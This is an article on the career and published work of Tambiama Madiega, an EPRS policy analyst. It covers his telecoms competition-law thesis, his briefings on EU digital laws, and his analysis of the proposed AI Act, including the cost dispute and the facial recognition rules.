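# Tambiama Madiega: legal training, career and digital policy work at the European Parliamentary Research Service

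## Legal training and telecoms research, to 2008

Tambiama Madiega is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) and has a doctorate in law. His best-known work is a briefing on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. He revised the briefing as the bill moved through the Parliament. He had earlier written papers on other digital laws and, before those, a doctoral thesis and a journal article on telecoms and competition law.

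Little information about Madiega's background is public. He supplied a short biography for a meeting of the parliamentary network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, and it appears on the network's website. It describes him as an EPRS policy analyst "specialising in digital topics", which it lists as e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, and intellectual property rights. It also says he has a PhD in law from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate university that European governments founded together. The biography is undated, but its list of topics does not include artificial intelligence, so Madiega may have written it before his AI papers.

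### The research service

The European Parliament formed EPRS on 1 November 2013 by bringing together several existing support services, according to the EPRS *About* page. One of its four directorates runs the library, another manages resources, and a third assesses the impact of EU laws and studies future trends. The fourth, the Members' Research Service, supplies every member of the Parliament with analysis of EU policy. Madiega works there, going by the credit on the blog version of his AI Act briefing, *Artificial intelligence act* (2021).

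According to the European Parliament's *DG for Parliamentary Research Services* page, analysts there mainly answer requests from individual members and write briefing notes for members as a group. The published papers are therefore probably only part of what an analyst writes, since replies to individual members would not obviously belong in a public series.

The series differ mostly in length. Dunn's short guide on a University of Leicester staff blog, *European Parliament Research Service EPRS* (2016), lists At a Glance notes at two pages, briefings at up to twelve and in-depth analyses at up to 36. Members read an At a Glance note before a plenary session. A briefing is long enough to follow a bill, a trade agreement or a part of the budget. The European Parliamentary Research Service now puts out nearly 1,000 publications a year across all formats.

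Two formats matter most for Madiega's later work. A briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress follows one bill, and its author revises it at key stages of the procedure. The version on the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page is the fourth edition. Anyone quoting the briefing needs to name the edition, because a sentence that was right about the Commission's 2021 proposal could be wrong about the 2024 law. The other format is the Legislative Train Schedule, the Parliament's online tracker of EU bills. Each file in it has a named EPRS author, and Madiega (2024) is the author of the AI Act file in the version dated 15 December 2024.

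In the mission statement on its *About EPRS* page, the European Parliamentary Research Service says it aims to provide "independent, objective and authoritative" analysis. The service belongs to the institution whose law-making it explains. It also writes for members of every party, many of whom will vote against each other on the bill being analysed, so an analyst has a practical reason to set out rival positions without picking one.

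The copy of the AI Act briefing that the European Parliament (2024) issued in September 2024 carries a disclaimer. It describes the document as background material for members and staff, and says that the content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that any opinions "should not be taken to represent an official position of the Parliament". The European Parliamentary Research Service printed the same words in the June 2023 edition. This is standard text, so it does not suggest that Madiega in particular had strayed into opinion. It does mean that a Madiega briefing does not represent the Parliament's view. Likewise, when a briefing reports the view of an academic or trade association, that does not show that Madiega shares it.

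### The 2008 thesis

The EUI's repository lists Madiega's doctoral thesis as *Interaction between EC competition law and sector-specific regulation in converging electronic communications markets*. "EC" stands for the European Community, the EU's forerunner in this area of law. Madiega defended the thesis on 27 September 2008 before a board that included Hanns Ullrich and Heike Schweitzer of the EUI, Paul Nihoul of the Université Catholique de Louvain and Catherine Prieto of Aix-Marseille.

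The repository spells the author's first name "Tambiana" rather than "Tambiama", and no document explicitly identifies this author as the EPRS analyst. There is little doubt that they are the same person, however, because they share a rare surname and a law doctorate from the same institute, and the thesis is on telecoms, one of the specialisms listed in the analyst's OECD biography.

The EUI restricts access to the thesis file, and the entry has no abstract, so the thesis's conclusions are not public. Judging by its title, the thesis concerns the EU's two ways of dealing with a telecoms company that is too powerful. Under competition law, an authority punishes the company after it has abused its position. Under sector-specific regulation, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, a national regulator imposes duties in advance on any company with enough market power, for instance a duty to let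 rivals connect to its network.

A 2002 reform tied telecoms regulation to competition law. Under the 1998 rules, directives fixed which areas of telecoms could be regulated, and a regulator could treat a company with 25% of a market as having significant market power. Under the new rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on market analysis and the assessment of significant market power* (2002), regulators had to define markets with the methods of competition law. They could impose duties only on a company whose position amounted to dominance, meaning it could act largely without regard to competitors, customers and consumers.

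An authority investigating an abuse looks at past events, while a telecoms regulator looks ahead and has to review its decision periodically. The Commission accepted that the two might therefore define the same market differently, even though they shared a method, and that one company could face both kinds of procedure at once over different problems. It also stressed that a finding of significant market power had no bearing on whether the company had abused that power. Convergence, the other key word in the thesis title, made markets harder to define because telephone, cable and internet networks were starting to carry the same services.

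### The 2006 article on market definition

The argument of one piece of this research is public. *Innovation and Market Definition under the EU Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications* (Madiega, 2006) dealt with the first step of the regulator's task. The article appeared in the journal *World Competition* two years before the thesis defence, and the EUI's repository lists it under the same "Tambiana" spelling. According to the publisher's abstract, it was shortlisted for the journal's first Young Writer Award.

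Market definition means deciding which products compete closely enough to count as one market. The rest of the analysis depends on it, because a company can be dominant only in relation to some market. The European Commission suggested a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test. In it, one company sells all of a given service and permanently raises the price by 5 to 10% while other prices stay the same. If the increase would be profitable, the service is a market of its own. If it would lose money because too many customers would switch to another service, the regulator adds that service and repeats the test on the larger group.

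Madiega began the article with the requirement that regulators assess a market over a reasonable future period, and questioned how they were applying it in an industry that innovates so fast. This was difficult because the Commission advised regulators to look first for evidence of how customers had responded to past price changes, and there is little such evidence for a service launched only a year earlier.

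The test measures demand-side and supply-side substitution. Demand-side substitution is customers switching to another product. Madiega wrote that regulators assessing it must take into account the pressure that emerging services put on established ones. Supply-side substitution is other companies switching their production to the service in question, quickly and at little extra cost. Madiega held that convergence was making this more important for drawing market boundaries. For example, a company that already has a cable network into people's homes can start selling telephone calls much more easily than a company starting from nothing.

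In the article, Madiega argued that regulators should include potential competitors when defining a market, provided they first establish that the newcomer could finance its entry and would profit from it. Potential competitors are companies that are not yet in the market and would need time and substantial investment to enter. The Commission told regulators to leave these companies out of the market definition and consider them afterwards, when judging whether any company in the market was dominant.

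The second half of the article applied this to Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), the technology for carrying telephone calls as internet data. Madiega thought VoIP put the existing market definitions at risk. He asked regulators to consider carefully whether one form of it, calls over a customer's broadband line, was a substitute for the traditional telephone. According to the abstract on the University of California's repository, regulators could not analyse the market consistently or apply ex ante regulation accurately without counting such services. Bundling made this more pressing, because when a company sells calls, broadband and television in one package, there may be no separate price for calls on which to run the test.

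### A worked example

In this invented example, a country has 1,000 customers for fixed-line calls. Each pays €20 a month and costs €8 to serve, leaving a margin of €12 and a total profit of €12,000. The regulator imagines a single company serving all of them and raising the price by 10%, to €22. The margin on each remaining customer rises to €14.

The question is how many customers the company can lose before the rise stops paying. If $L$ is the share who leave, profit after the rise is $14 \times 1{,}000 \times (1 - L)$. This equals the old €12,000 when

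$$L = \frac{2}{14} \approx 14.3\%$$

Economists call this share the critical loss.

| Customers who switch to internet calls | Profit after the price rise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | €13,300 | The rise pays, so fixed-line calls are a separate market |
| 200 (20%) | €11,200 | The rise loses money, so internet calls join the market |

Now suppose that the former state monopoly serves 800 of the 1,000 fixed-line customers, and that another 1,000 people buy internet calls from other companies. In the narrow market the former monopoly has 80%. In the wide one it has 800 customers out of 2,000, or 40%. A market share does not settle dominance by itself, but the case for imposing duties in advance is much weaker at 40% than at 80%. (Under the 1998 rules either figure would have cleared the 25% threshold.)

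The European Commission cautioned that a calculation like this has to start from a competitive price. A company that has already pushed its price to the limit will lose customers at the next rise, which makes poor substitutes look like good ones. The Commission also cautioned that customers may stay because switching is expensive, even when the other service would suit them. But in its view a cheap, low-quality service could be an effective substitute for a better, more expensive one, so internet calls did not have to match the quality of the traditional telephone.

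Madiega's proposal about potential competition makes a difference when a competitor has not yet entered the market. Suppose only 50 customers would switch today, but a cable company has the money to launch internet calls in eighteen months, could expect a profit, and would raise that number to 200. Under the Commission's method, the regulator defines the market as fixed-line calls alone and considers the cable company later, as a possible reason to doubt that the former monopoly's 80% share gives it lasting power. Madiega would have the regulator include internet calls in the market from the start.

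### How the proposal fared

There is a good case for Madiega's order of analysis, because if a market definition has to be forward-looking, it is odd to leave out an entry that the regulator can already foresee. The 2002 guidelines were not entirely consistent on this point either. In the passage on supply-side substitution, the European Commission allowed regulators to consider whether companies outside the market might enter it "within a reasonable time frame" after a price rise. That sounds much like potential competition, and Madiega could build on the wording.

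The Commission kept the two steps apart because a supply-side substitute responds promptly and at little cost, so it restrains prices now, while a potential entrant has to spend money it cannot recover and may take longer. In the Commission's view, a company that owned some of the necessary equipment was not a supply-side substitute if it would need significant further investment to sell the service at a profit. Madiega's condition about finance and profitability partly addresses this, but a practical problem remains. The cable company in the example has no call customers yet, so including it in the market does not change the market shares. The regulator still has to judge how much the company's future entry restrains prices today, a judgement the Commission had left to the second step.

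A wider market definition helps a former monopoly when other companies sell the internet calls. If the former monopoly sells most of them itself, it remains dominant in the wider market, and the regulator could then extend the duties to its new service. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's warning against regulating emerging markets too early.

Twelve years after Madiega's article, the European Commission replaced its guidance and stated the opposite rule more firmly than before. Under its *Guidelines on market analysis and the assessment of significant market power* (2018), potential competition is considered "not at the stage of market definition" but when assessing whether the market is effectively competitive, again because of the sunk cost of entry. The Commission cited its own 1997 notice for this, so the position predated the article, and nothing suggests that the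 Commission had Madiega's argument in mind. The rest of the article was closer to the Commission's views. In 2002 the Commission had already observed that the internet could carry voice in competition with the ordinary telephone, and in 2018 it described supply-side substitution as particularly relevant to network industries, because one network can provide several kinds of service.

No public source mentions an earlier degree, another academic article from these years or a job before EPRS. The University of California's copy of the article is filed under Berkeley, which is weak evidence that Madiega spent time there, and nothing else supports it. Madiega cannot have gone straight from Florence to EPRS, because the Parliament created EPRS five years after the thesis defence.

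## Papers on the EU's digital laws before the AI Act

Madiega's earliest known signed paper for EPRS came out on 13 May 2015, more than six years after the thesis defence and eighteen months after EPRS was founded. Madiega may have joined earlier and answered members' requests at first, so the paper's date is only the latest possible start date.

Over the next seven years Madiega signed papers on e-commerce, copyright, telecoms, online platforms and the ethics of AI. Privacy in communications would fit this list, but Monteleone (2017) signed the EPRS briefing on that subject, *Reform of the e-Privacy Directive*. (The Commission gave up on that bill in 2025, so the 2002 directive it was meant to replace still applies.)

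### Buying and watching across borders

The May 2015 paper appeared a week after the Commission published its Digital Single Market Strategy, a plan to remove barriers to online trade between EU countries. Madiega (2015) dealt with one of those barriers, geo-blocking. Online sellers that geo-block refuse to sell to customers from another EU country, or automatically redirect them to a local version of the site, often with higher prices. They can tell where customers are from by their IP address, their postal address or the country that issued their credit card. Geo-blocking also stops people abroad from watching television channels they pay for at home. According to Commission figures that Madiega quoted, 74% of the complaints European Consumer Centres received about price differences and other geographical discrimination concerned cross-border online purchases.

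The Commission did not want to ban all geo-blocking, since a shop might have a good reason to treat a foreign customer differently, such as a higher delivery cost. Madiega described three ways it planned to deal with the rest. It would propose legislation in the first half of 2016, perhaps by amending the e-Commerce Directive, the EU's basic law on online services since 2000. It had opened an inquiry into whether contracts between suppliers and online sellers broke competition law by dividing the market along national borders. It would also make films and other works easier to license for several countries at once, as part of a wider copyright reform.

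The paper's section on competition, which is close to Madiega's doctoral subject, discusses case law in the most depth. In the Murphy case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the owner of sports broadcasting rights could license them exclusively, country by country. But it held that a ban on importing, selling or using satellite decoder cards from another member state broke competition law. Madiega inferred that courts would rarely accept absolute territorial protection, and thought the ruling might lead to wider reform of how companies distribute films and television across borders.

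The paper ends with reactions to the Commission's plans. EDiMA, a trade association for online platforms, supported the Commission but wanted it to respect the freedom to conduct business. The consumer organisation BEUC thought geo-blocking contradicted the idea of a single market. Film distributors pointed out that film financing depends on selling the rights separately in each territory. In the Parliament, the liberal and centre-right groups welcomed the plans, while the Greens strongly criticised the Commission for stopping short of a full copyright reform. Madiega did not take a side. The resulting regulation has prohibited unjustified geo-blocking since December 2018, but it does not cover films and television.

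Madiega's *EU copyright reform* (October 2015) dealt with the territoriality of copyright. An author or company acquires and enforces copyright separately in each country, which is why film distributors can sell rights country by country. One option Madiega listed was to extend the approach of the Satellite and Cable Directive to the internet. Under that directive, a satellite broadcast legally takes place only in the country where the broadcaster sends the signal up, so the broadcaster needs permission only there. Another option was to harmonise the exceptions that let people use works without permission. The most ambitious was a single copyright law for the whole EU, which Madiega said would first need a thorough assessment of costs and benefits. Directives passed in 2019 partly carried out the first two options by extending the satellite rule to some of broadcasters' online programmes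 and making a few exceptions compulsory, but copyright is still national.

The Commission used a similar legal fiction to help travellers. Madiega's *Cross-border portability of online content services* (2016) is a briefing in the EU Legislation in Progress series on a bill about streaming subscriptions. The bill would treat the service as taking place only in the country where the subscriber permanently lives. A subscriber living in Belgium who watched a film on holiday in Spain would count as watching it in Belgium, so the provider would not need a Spanish licence.

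Madiega's April 2017 edition of the briefing begins with the compromise that negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had reached that February. The new text made clear that providers of free services could offer portability too. The Parliament had yet to approve it when the edition came out. The rules have applied since April 2018.

### Network neutrality

Madiega returned to telecoms in November 2015 with *The EU rules on network neutrality*, a briefing on a regulation the Parliament had adopted on 27 October. Network neutrality is the principle that an internet service provider should treat all traffic equally. Without it, a provider could slow down a video service that competes with its own, or charge the service for normal speed.

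The regulation had safeguards to stop providers from getting round the principle, but commentators saw loopholes. Madiega reported that they worried about how regulators would apply the rules on "reasonable" traffic management, which providers need to deal with congestion; specialised services, which run over the same network but outside the ordinary internet; and zero rating, where using a particular app does not count towards a customer's data allowance. Zero rating gives customers a reason to prefer the favoured app over its rivals, even though it blocks none of them.

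Madiega's summary includes an unattributed recommendation for common guidance to prevent countries from applying the rules differently. This was uncontroversial, since the regulation already required the EU's telecoms regulators to write joint guidelines. The regulation has applied since April 2016, and the regulators published the guidelines that August.

### The 2019 paper on AI ethics

Madiega's first known paper on AI is *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*, from September 2019. It is about guidelines written by an independent group of experts that the Commission had set up in June 2018. According to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's tasks were to write ethical guidelines for people working with AI and to recommend policies and investments. The group published the guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh,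 *European Commission*, 2019).

The experts proposed seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- People should be able to oversee the system and make their own decisions.
- It should be safe and technically robust.
- It should protect privacy and handle data properly.
- Its workings should be transparent.
- It should treat people fairly and without discrimination.
- It should be good for society and the environment.
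- Someone should be accountable for it.

The guidelines were not legally binding, as Euronews noted in *EU issues ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). An expert group cannot make EU law, which requires the Commission to propose a bill and the Parliament and the Council to agree on it. A company that ignored the guidelines faced no penalty unless it also broke an existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

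Madiega collected four criticisms of the EU's ethical guidelines on AI from stakeholders. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, listed them in *European Parliamentary Research Service Issues a Briefing Paper on Implementing EU's Ethical Guidelines on AI*. The stakeholders said that the wording was unclear, that the guidelines did not rank their principles, and that no regulator monitored or enforced them. They also said that companies might face different rules in different countries, because France, Germany, Finland and the UK were developing their own policies.

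The guidelines did not rank their requirements, which matters when two of them conflict. For example, a hospital could make a diagnostic system more accurate, and so safer, by training it on more patient records, but this might compromise patients' privacy. The lack of a regulator was probably a more serious problem, because even clear guidelines do little if nobody checks whether companies follow them.

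The paper then set out what the EU could do next. It could clarify the guidelines, support technical standards and certificates for ethical AI that built on what industry was already doing, or legislate. Proposals under discussion included rules for AI in healthcare, a law on facial recognition, and a law on the transparency of automated decisions, with a new body to regulate them. Madiega also described what the United States, China, Canada, Australia and other countries were doing.

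The paper presents these as options without choosing among them. Inside Privacy quoted its sentence on legislation, which says that a number of binding instruments "could be adopted to translate ethical rules into hard law". In his own summary, Madiega describes the demands for clearer guidelines, standards and binding law as "calls" made by others. The timing favoured legislation, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had already promised a bill. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the guidelines are still voluntary.

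### Who is responsible for what users post

In May 2020 Madiega (2020) wrote an in-depth analysis of the liability of online intermediaries, the companies that carry or store other people's content. The law at the time, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, exempted three activities from liability on certain conditions: passing on data ("mere conduit"), storing it temporarily to speed up delivery (caching), and hosting (Moscon, 2020).

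The exemption for hosts is the one that matters most to social media and online marketplaces. If a user advertises a counterfeit handbag on a marketplace, the marketplace is not liable as long as it does not know about the advertisement. If the brand's owner reports the advertisement, the marketplace has to remove it quickly or lose the exemption. If it loses the exemption, a court still has to decide under national law whether it is liable. The directive also barred governments from requiring hosts to check everything that users upload.

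The directive predates large social networks, and it was unclear how it applied to companies that rank and recommend their users' posts. The European Parliament's study *Providers Liability* (2017), which Madiega did not write, had already examined which companies count as genuine hosts and when they lose their protection. Madiega's 2020 analysis described the existing rules, the gaps in how they worked and the main proposals for reform. Judging by its abstract, Madiega reported a debate and did not make a new proposal. The analysis was well timed, because the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) that December.

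Madiega's *Digital services act* (2021) followed the bill through three editions, the last from November 2022. The DSA kept the liability exemption for hosts almost unchanged. Under the old rules, a host that looked for illegal content might lose the exemption by finding some, but under the DSA, a company does not lose it just because it searches voluntarily and in good faith.

The DSA introduced duties that increase with a company's role and size, which Madiega called "layered responsibilities". All intermediaries have basic duties. Hosts must also give people a way to report illegal content, and must explain the decision when they remove a user's post. Online platforms, which show users' content to the public, must also let users appeal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce the risks that their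 services pose to society, and pay for independent audits. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024, and Bakutienė's *Digital Services Act* (2026) describes it as the current law.

### Digital sovereignty

Madiega's *Digital sovereignty for Europe* came out in July 2020 as an "Ideas Paper" in an EPRS series on making the EU more resilient during the coronavirus pandemic. Madiega defined digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. This included protecting itself against foreign companies and governments and developing its own technology, sometimes with foreign companies.

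The worry was that Europe depended too much on others. Madiega wrote that the EU was behind the United States and China in private AI investment. American and Asian companies dominated the cloud storage market, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 gave American authorities wide powers to obtain foreigners' data. During the pandemic, France and some other countries wanted to design their own apps for tracing infections, but technical choices by Apple and Google hindered them.

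The EU already had strict data protection rules, which some multinational companies had adopted worldwide. A 2016 directive, since replaced by a stricter one, required companies in sectors such as energy and banking to prevent and report security incidents, and another law had created a voluntary system of cybersecurity certificates. Madiega also described the EU's hope that high ethical standards for AI would give European companies a commercial advantage if customers came to prefer products that met them, but the paper contained no evidence that customers would.

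Madiega grouped the possible next steps under three aims: building a framework for data, promoting a trustworthy environment, and adapting competition and regulatory rules. One idea for data was a European cloud network, which France and Germany had proposed under the name Gaia-X. A smaller idea came from Barcelona, whose contracts required companies to give the city, in machine-readable form, the data they gathered while providing public services. Madiega suggested that the EU could spread the practice if it proved useful.

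Madiega's own judgement is easier to see in *Digital sovereignty for Europe* than in the other papers. Madiega called a secure European data framework and investment in new technology "paramount", without attributing that view to anyone. Digital Watch, in *EPRS issues study on EU digital sovereignty*, went further, presenting greater self-reliance as the study's conclusion. The summary on the paper's European Parliament page is more guarded, saying that support for the policy has been growing and that the paper gives an overview of measures that others have proposed or are discussing.

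### Rules for gatekeepers

In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) alongside the DSA. The DMA is about the power of very large platforms over other businesses. These platforms are called gatekeepers because businesses have to go through them to reach customers. An app developer, for instance, can hardly avoid Apple's and Google's app stores.

Madiega's *Digital markets act* (2021) also went through three editions. The summary on the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* page describes the law as a "shift from ex-post anti-trust intervention to ex ante regulation". This is the distinction at the centre of Madiega's thesis, now applied to platforms. "Shift" is a little strong, because the EU's competition rules still apply in full and the DMA complements them, as Morais (2026) pointed out in *A Look at the EU's Digital Markets Act*.

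Under the Digital Markets Act, size largely determines which companies are gatekeepers. The law firm Lewis Silkin gave the thresholds in *EU progresses Digital Markets Act* while the bill was still under negotiation. A company needs a market value of at least €75 billion or an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion. It must also run a service, such as a browser or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

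A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' products, or use private data from businesses on its platform to compete with them. It must also let people uninstall apps that came with their phone.

According to the third edition of the briefing, from November 2022, these rules would "radically change" how large platforms could operate. It gave mid-2023 as the expected date for the Commission to name the first gatekeepers, and around mid-2024 for it to start enforcing their duties. The DMA as a whole has applied since 2 May 2023. The Commission named six companies as gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had to comply from March 2024.

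## Explaining the proposed AI Act, 2021 and 2022

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months after its bills on digital services and gatekeepers. Over the next fourteen months, Madiega worked on three papers about it: an analysis of facial recognition, the first edition of the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, and a shorter study of "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

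The briefing came out in November 2021 with Madiega as its only author. By then, the Parliament had appointed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, to steer the bill through, but he had not yet published a draft report. The briefing therefore covers the Commission's text and other people's reactions to it.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission had first relied on voluntary ethics guidelines. For the AI Act, it borrowed the method of EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer of toys or lifts shows that a product meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it throughout the EU. Foreign companies would also have to comply if they sold AI systems in the EU or if people there used the systems' output. Systems exclusively for military use would be exempt.

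The draft defined an AI system as software that uses a technique from an official list to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set. The list had three groups: machine learning, in which a program learns from data; systems built on logic and stored knowledge; and statistical methods. The Commission could add techniques later without a new law. Madiega called the definition "broad" and noted that it largely followed one from the OECD. Including statistics made it especially broad, since many ordinary forecasting programs use methods much older than what most people call AI.

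The duties depended on how risky the use was:

| Risk level | Example | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A public authority gives citizens a social score | Ban |
| High | A school uses AI to assess students | Checks before sale and continuing duties |
| Limited | A company puts a chatbot on its website | Duty to be open about the use of AI |
| Low or minimal | An email service filters spam | No new duties |

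(The spam filter comes from the 2024 edition, because the first edition had no example for the lowest level.)

Most of the bill was about high-risk systems. Some were products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others were for use in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Providers would have to manage risks, use suitable training data, allow for human oversight and protect their systems against cyberattacks. Before selling a system, they would also have to assess whether it met the requirements. National authorities could inspect the source code and take a system off the market, and fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

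### How the briefing handles disagreement

Madiega arranged the reactions by topic and attributed each to an organisation or a group of academics. According to a note, the section on stakeholders gives only "a flavour of the debate".

Industry bodies wanted a narrower definition of AI. The Big Data Value Association complained that the draft covered even the simplest search and sorting algorithms. AmCham, the American chamber of commerce in the EU, wanted a definition limited to high-risk applications.

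Academics disagreed about the definition of AI. Martin Ebers and colleagues thought it was too broad and asked for exemptions for research and open-source software. Nathalie Smuha and colleagues worried about harmful systems that would fall outside it. They proposed that in high-risk areas the law should cover every computational system, whether or not it counted as AI. There is a good case for this, because someone who wrongly loses a welfare benefit is no better off if the program responsible was a simple formula. But it would also have imposed duties on more companies, which industry feared.

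Civil rights groups mostly wanted more bans. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and others called for a ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places, and for limits on predictive policing and the use of AI at borders. Access Now, which defends users' digital rights, thought the list of banned practices was too vague and wanted it to include emotion recognition. The consumer organisation BEUC pointed out that the ban on social scoring applied to public authorities but not to private companies.

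The academics criticised the proposal for letting providers assess most high-risk systems themselves when those systems fell outside existing product-safety law. Only biometric identification needed an outside body. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that most providers could simply declare that their systems complied. Smuha and colleagues suggested independent assessment for some systems before anyone used them. The powers of national authorities partly address this criticism, but an inspection after a sale may come too late for people the system has already harmed, and authorities need enough staff who understand the technology.

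Providers could also show compliance by following technical standards, which private standards organisations would write. Ebers and colleagues objected that consumer groups and other civil society organisations could not influence these standards, and that nobody could challenge them in court. They wanted the law itself to set the basic requirements and the standards to fill in the detail.

The draft also gave individuals no right to complain to the authorities or to sue a provider for breaking the Act's rules. A student treated unfairly by an exam-marking system would have had to rely on other laws, such as data protection or discrimination law. This gap probably came from the product-safety model, which mainly places duties on companies that make and sell things. Smuha and colleagues proposed an explicit right of redress and a right for citizens to be consulted on changes to the high-risk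 list.

Madiega did not say which of these amendments the Parliament should adopt, though the wording is not perfectly neutral. Madiega wrote that commentators "deplore a crucial gap" on individual rights, which attributes the regret to them but treats the gap as a fact. The first-page overview mentions calls for more bans and stronger enforcement but leaves out industry's worries about cost, so a member who read only that page would have got a one-sided idea of the criticism.

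### The dispute over cost

Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Centre for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published the estimate in July 2021.

In a summary of ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Centre argued that the high-risk list was long and that every system on it came with many duties. The number of systems was also likely to grow quickly. The Commission wanted 75% of European businesses to use AI by the end of the decade, which the Centre thought could be up to ten times as many as did then. The Centre also expected the law to deter investment in start-ups and drive founders abroad, but did not quantify these effects.

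The Centre had based its estimate on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two partners. That study put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of investment in an AI system. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Centre had probably multiplied this 17% by a high estimate of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025.

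CEPS had two objections to this. The main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total (the Commission expected 5 to 15%). And a company would pay the full 17% only if it had done none of the work the law required. CEPS thought it safe to assume that companies already did some of it, such as making sure their systems were accurate.

The share of high-risk systems makes an enormous difference. If €31 billion is 17% of all AI investment, the total is about €182 billion, and the cost for a high-risk share $s$ is

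$$0.17 \times s \times €182\text{ billion}$$

| High-risk share of AI investment | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion |
| 35% | €10.8 billion |
| 15% | €4.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.5 billion |

These figures are rough, and they still assume that companies start from nothing. The 35% comes from the Centre's claim that about 35% of the economy's sectors, by value, were high-risk. CEPS rejected that too, because the draft listed particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered only systems that assess students or help decide who is admitted.

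The two think tanks also disagreed about the cost to small businesses. The Centre said that one high-risk product could cost a small company up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to run. It suspected that the Centre had added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. CEPS accepted that these costs mattered to small companies, but said that a company would not pay the set-up cost if it already had such a system, and would pay less for its later products.

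In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended the estimate by saying that it included the cost of quality management, which the Commission's impact assessment had left out. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had quality management systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". Mueller also said that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. That is true, but if CEPS was right about the calculation, the €31 billion estimate is based on counting all AI systems as high-risk. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed" and that the Centre stood by it.

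Haataja and Bryson published another reply, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, that August. They pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study were separate documents, and that the Commission had left some of the study's costs out of its assessment. The Centre had apparently missed this. Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission's analysis and listed points that it should explain further.

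CEPS has the better argument. It was defending its own study, but anyone can check in the bill that the main duties do not apply to all AI. Its 10% figure is less certain, and CEPS acknowledged that other researchers might reasonably choose a different number.

All these replies were public before the briefing came out. The 2021 text includes the dispute, and the 2024 edition repeats the passage almost word for word in the past tense. Madiega introduced the dispute as a matter of "opposing views", gave the Centre's two figures, and added that experts at CEPS and "other economists" challenged them. A link in the 2024 edition suggests that the "other economists" are Haataja and Bryson. The term fits them only loosely, since *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How we Could Make it Even Better* (2022) lists Haataja as the chief executive of a Finnish company and Bryson as a professor of ethics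 and technology.

Madiega does not take a side in the briefing. It describes the Centre as "representing large online platforms", so readers can tell that the Centre may have an interest in the outcome, but the only numbers in the passage are the Centre's. Madiega left out the 10% assumption, so a member could learn that the estimate was disputed but not that it might be ten times too high.

### Facial recognition

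*Regulating facial recognition in the EU* (Madiega and Mildebrath, 2021) had already dealt with the most contentious part of the bill that September. Hendrik Mildebrath is a full co-author, and the byline does not show who wrote which part.

Facial recognition can verify that people are who they claim to be, identify a stranger in a crowd, or sort people into categories. It can help the police, but it makes mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. It can also make it hard to stay anonymous in public.

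The EU already had strict rules that applied to facial recognition, but people disagreed about whether they were enough. The rules were in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, two data protection laws (one specifically for law enforcement) and the laws against discrimination. None of these was specifically about facial recognition. Courts could interpret them broadly to fill the gaps, but Madiega and Mildebrath thought the law would still be uncertain and complicated. They did not attribute this judgement to anyone else, so it seems to be their own.

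The AI Act would add rules for facial recognition that depended on how it was used. The police could not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places unless their country chose to allow it and a court or other authority approved. Countries could allow it only for searching for victims such as missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Other uses, such as at borders, in shops or in schools, would be allowed if the system passed the checks for high-risk AI. Systems that only sorted people into categories would face few requirements beyond transparency.

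Some critics rejected this way of dividing the uses because a system that guesses people's ethnicity from their faces can help someone discriminate against them without identifying them by name. Critics also thought that countries had too much freedom over police use, and that the bill relied on standards and self-regulation without proper public oversight. Some wanted a complete ban. The EU's data protection authorities, whose position Madiega included in the November briefing, called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places. National home affairs ministers, by contrast, worried that the bill would restrict the police too much.

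Madiega and Mildebrath also looked abroad and found very few binding rules on facial recognition, even in the United States and China. They saw an opportunity for governments to discuss controls together, but the paper's summary does not recommend a particular option for the EU.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In the argument over costs, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted every EU country to have a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company can find out how the rules apply before it starts selling the product, and the regulator learns about the technology.

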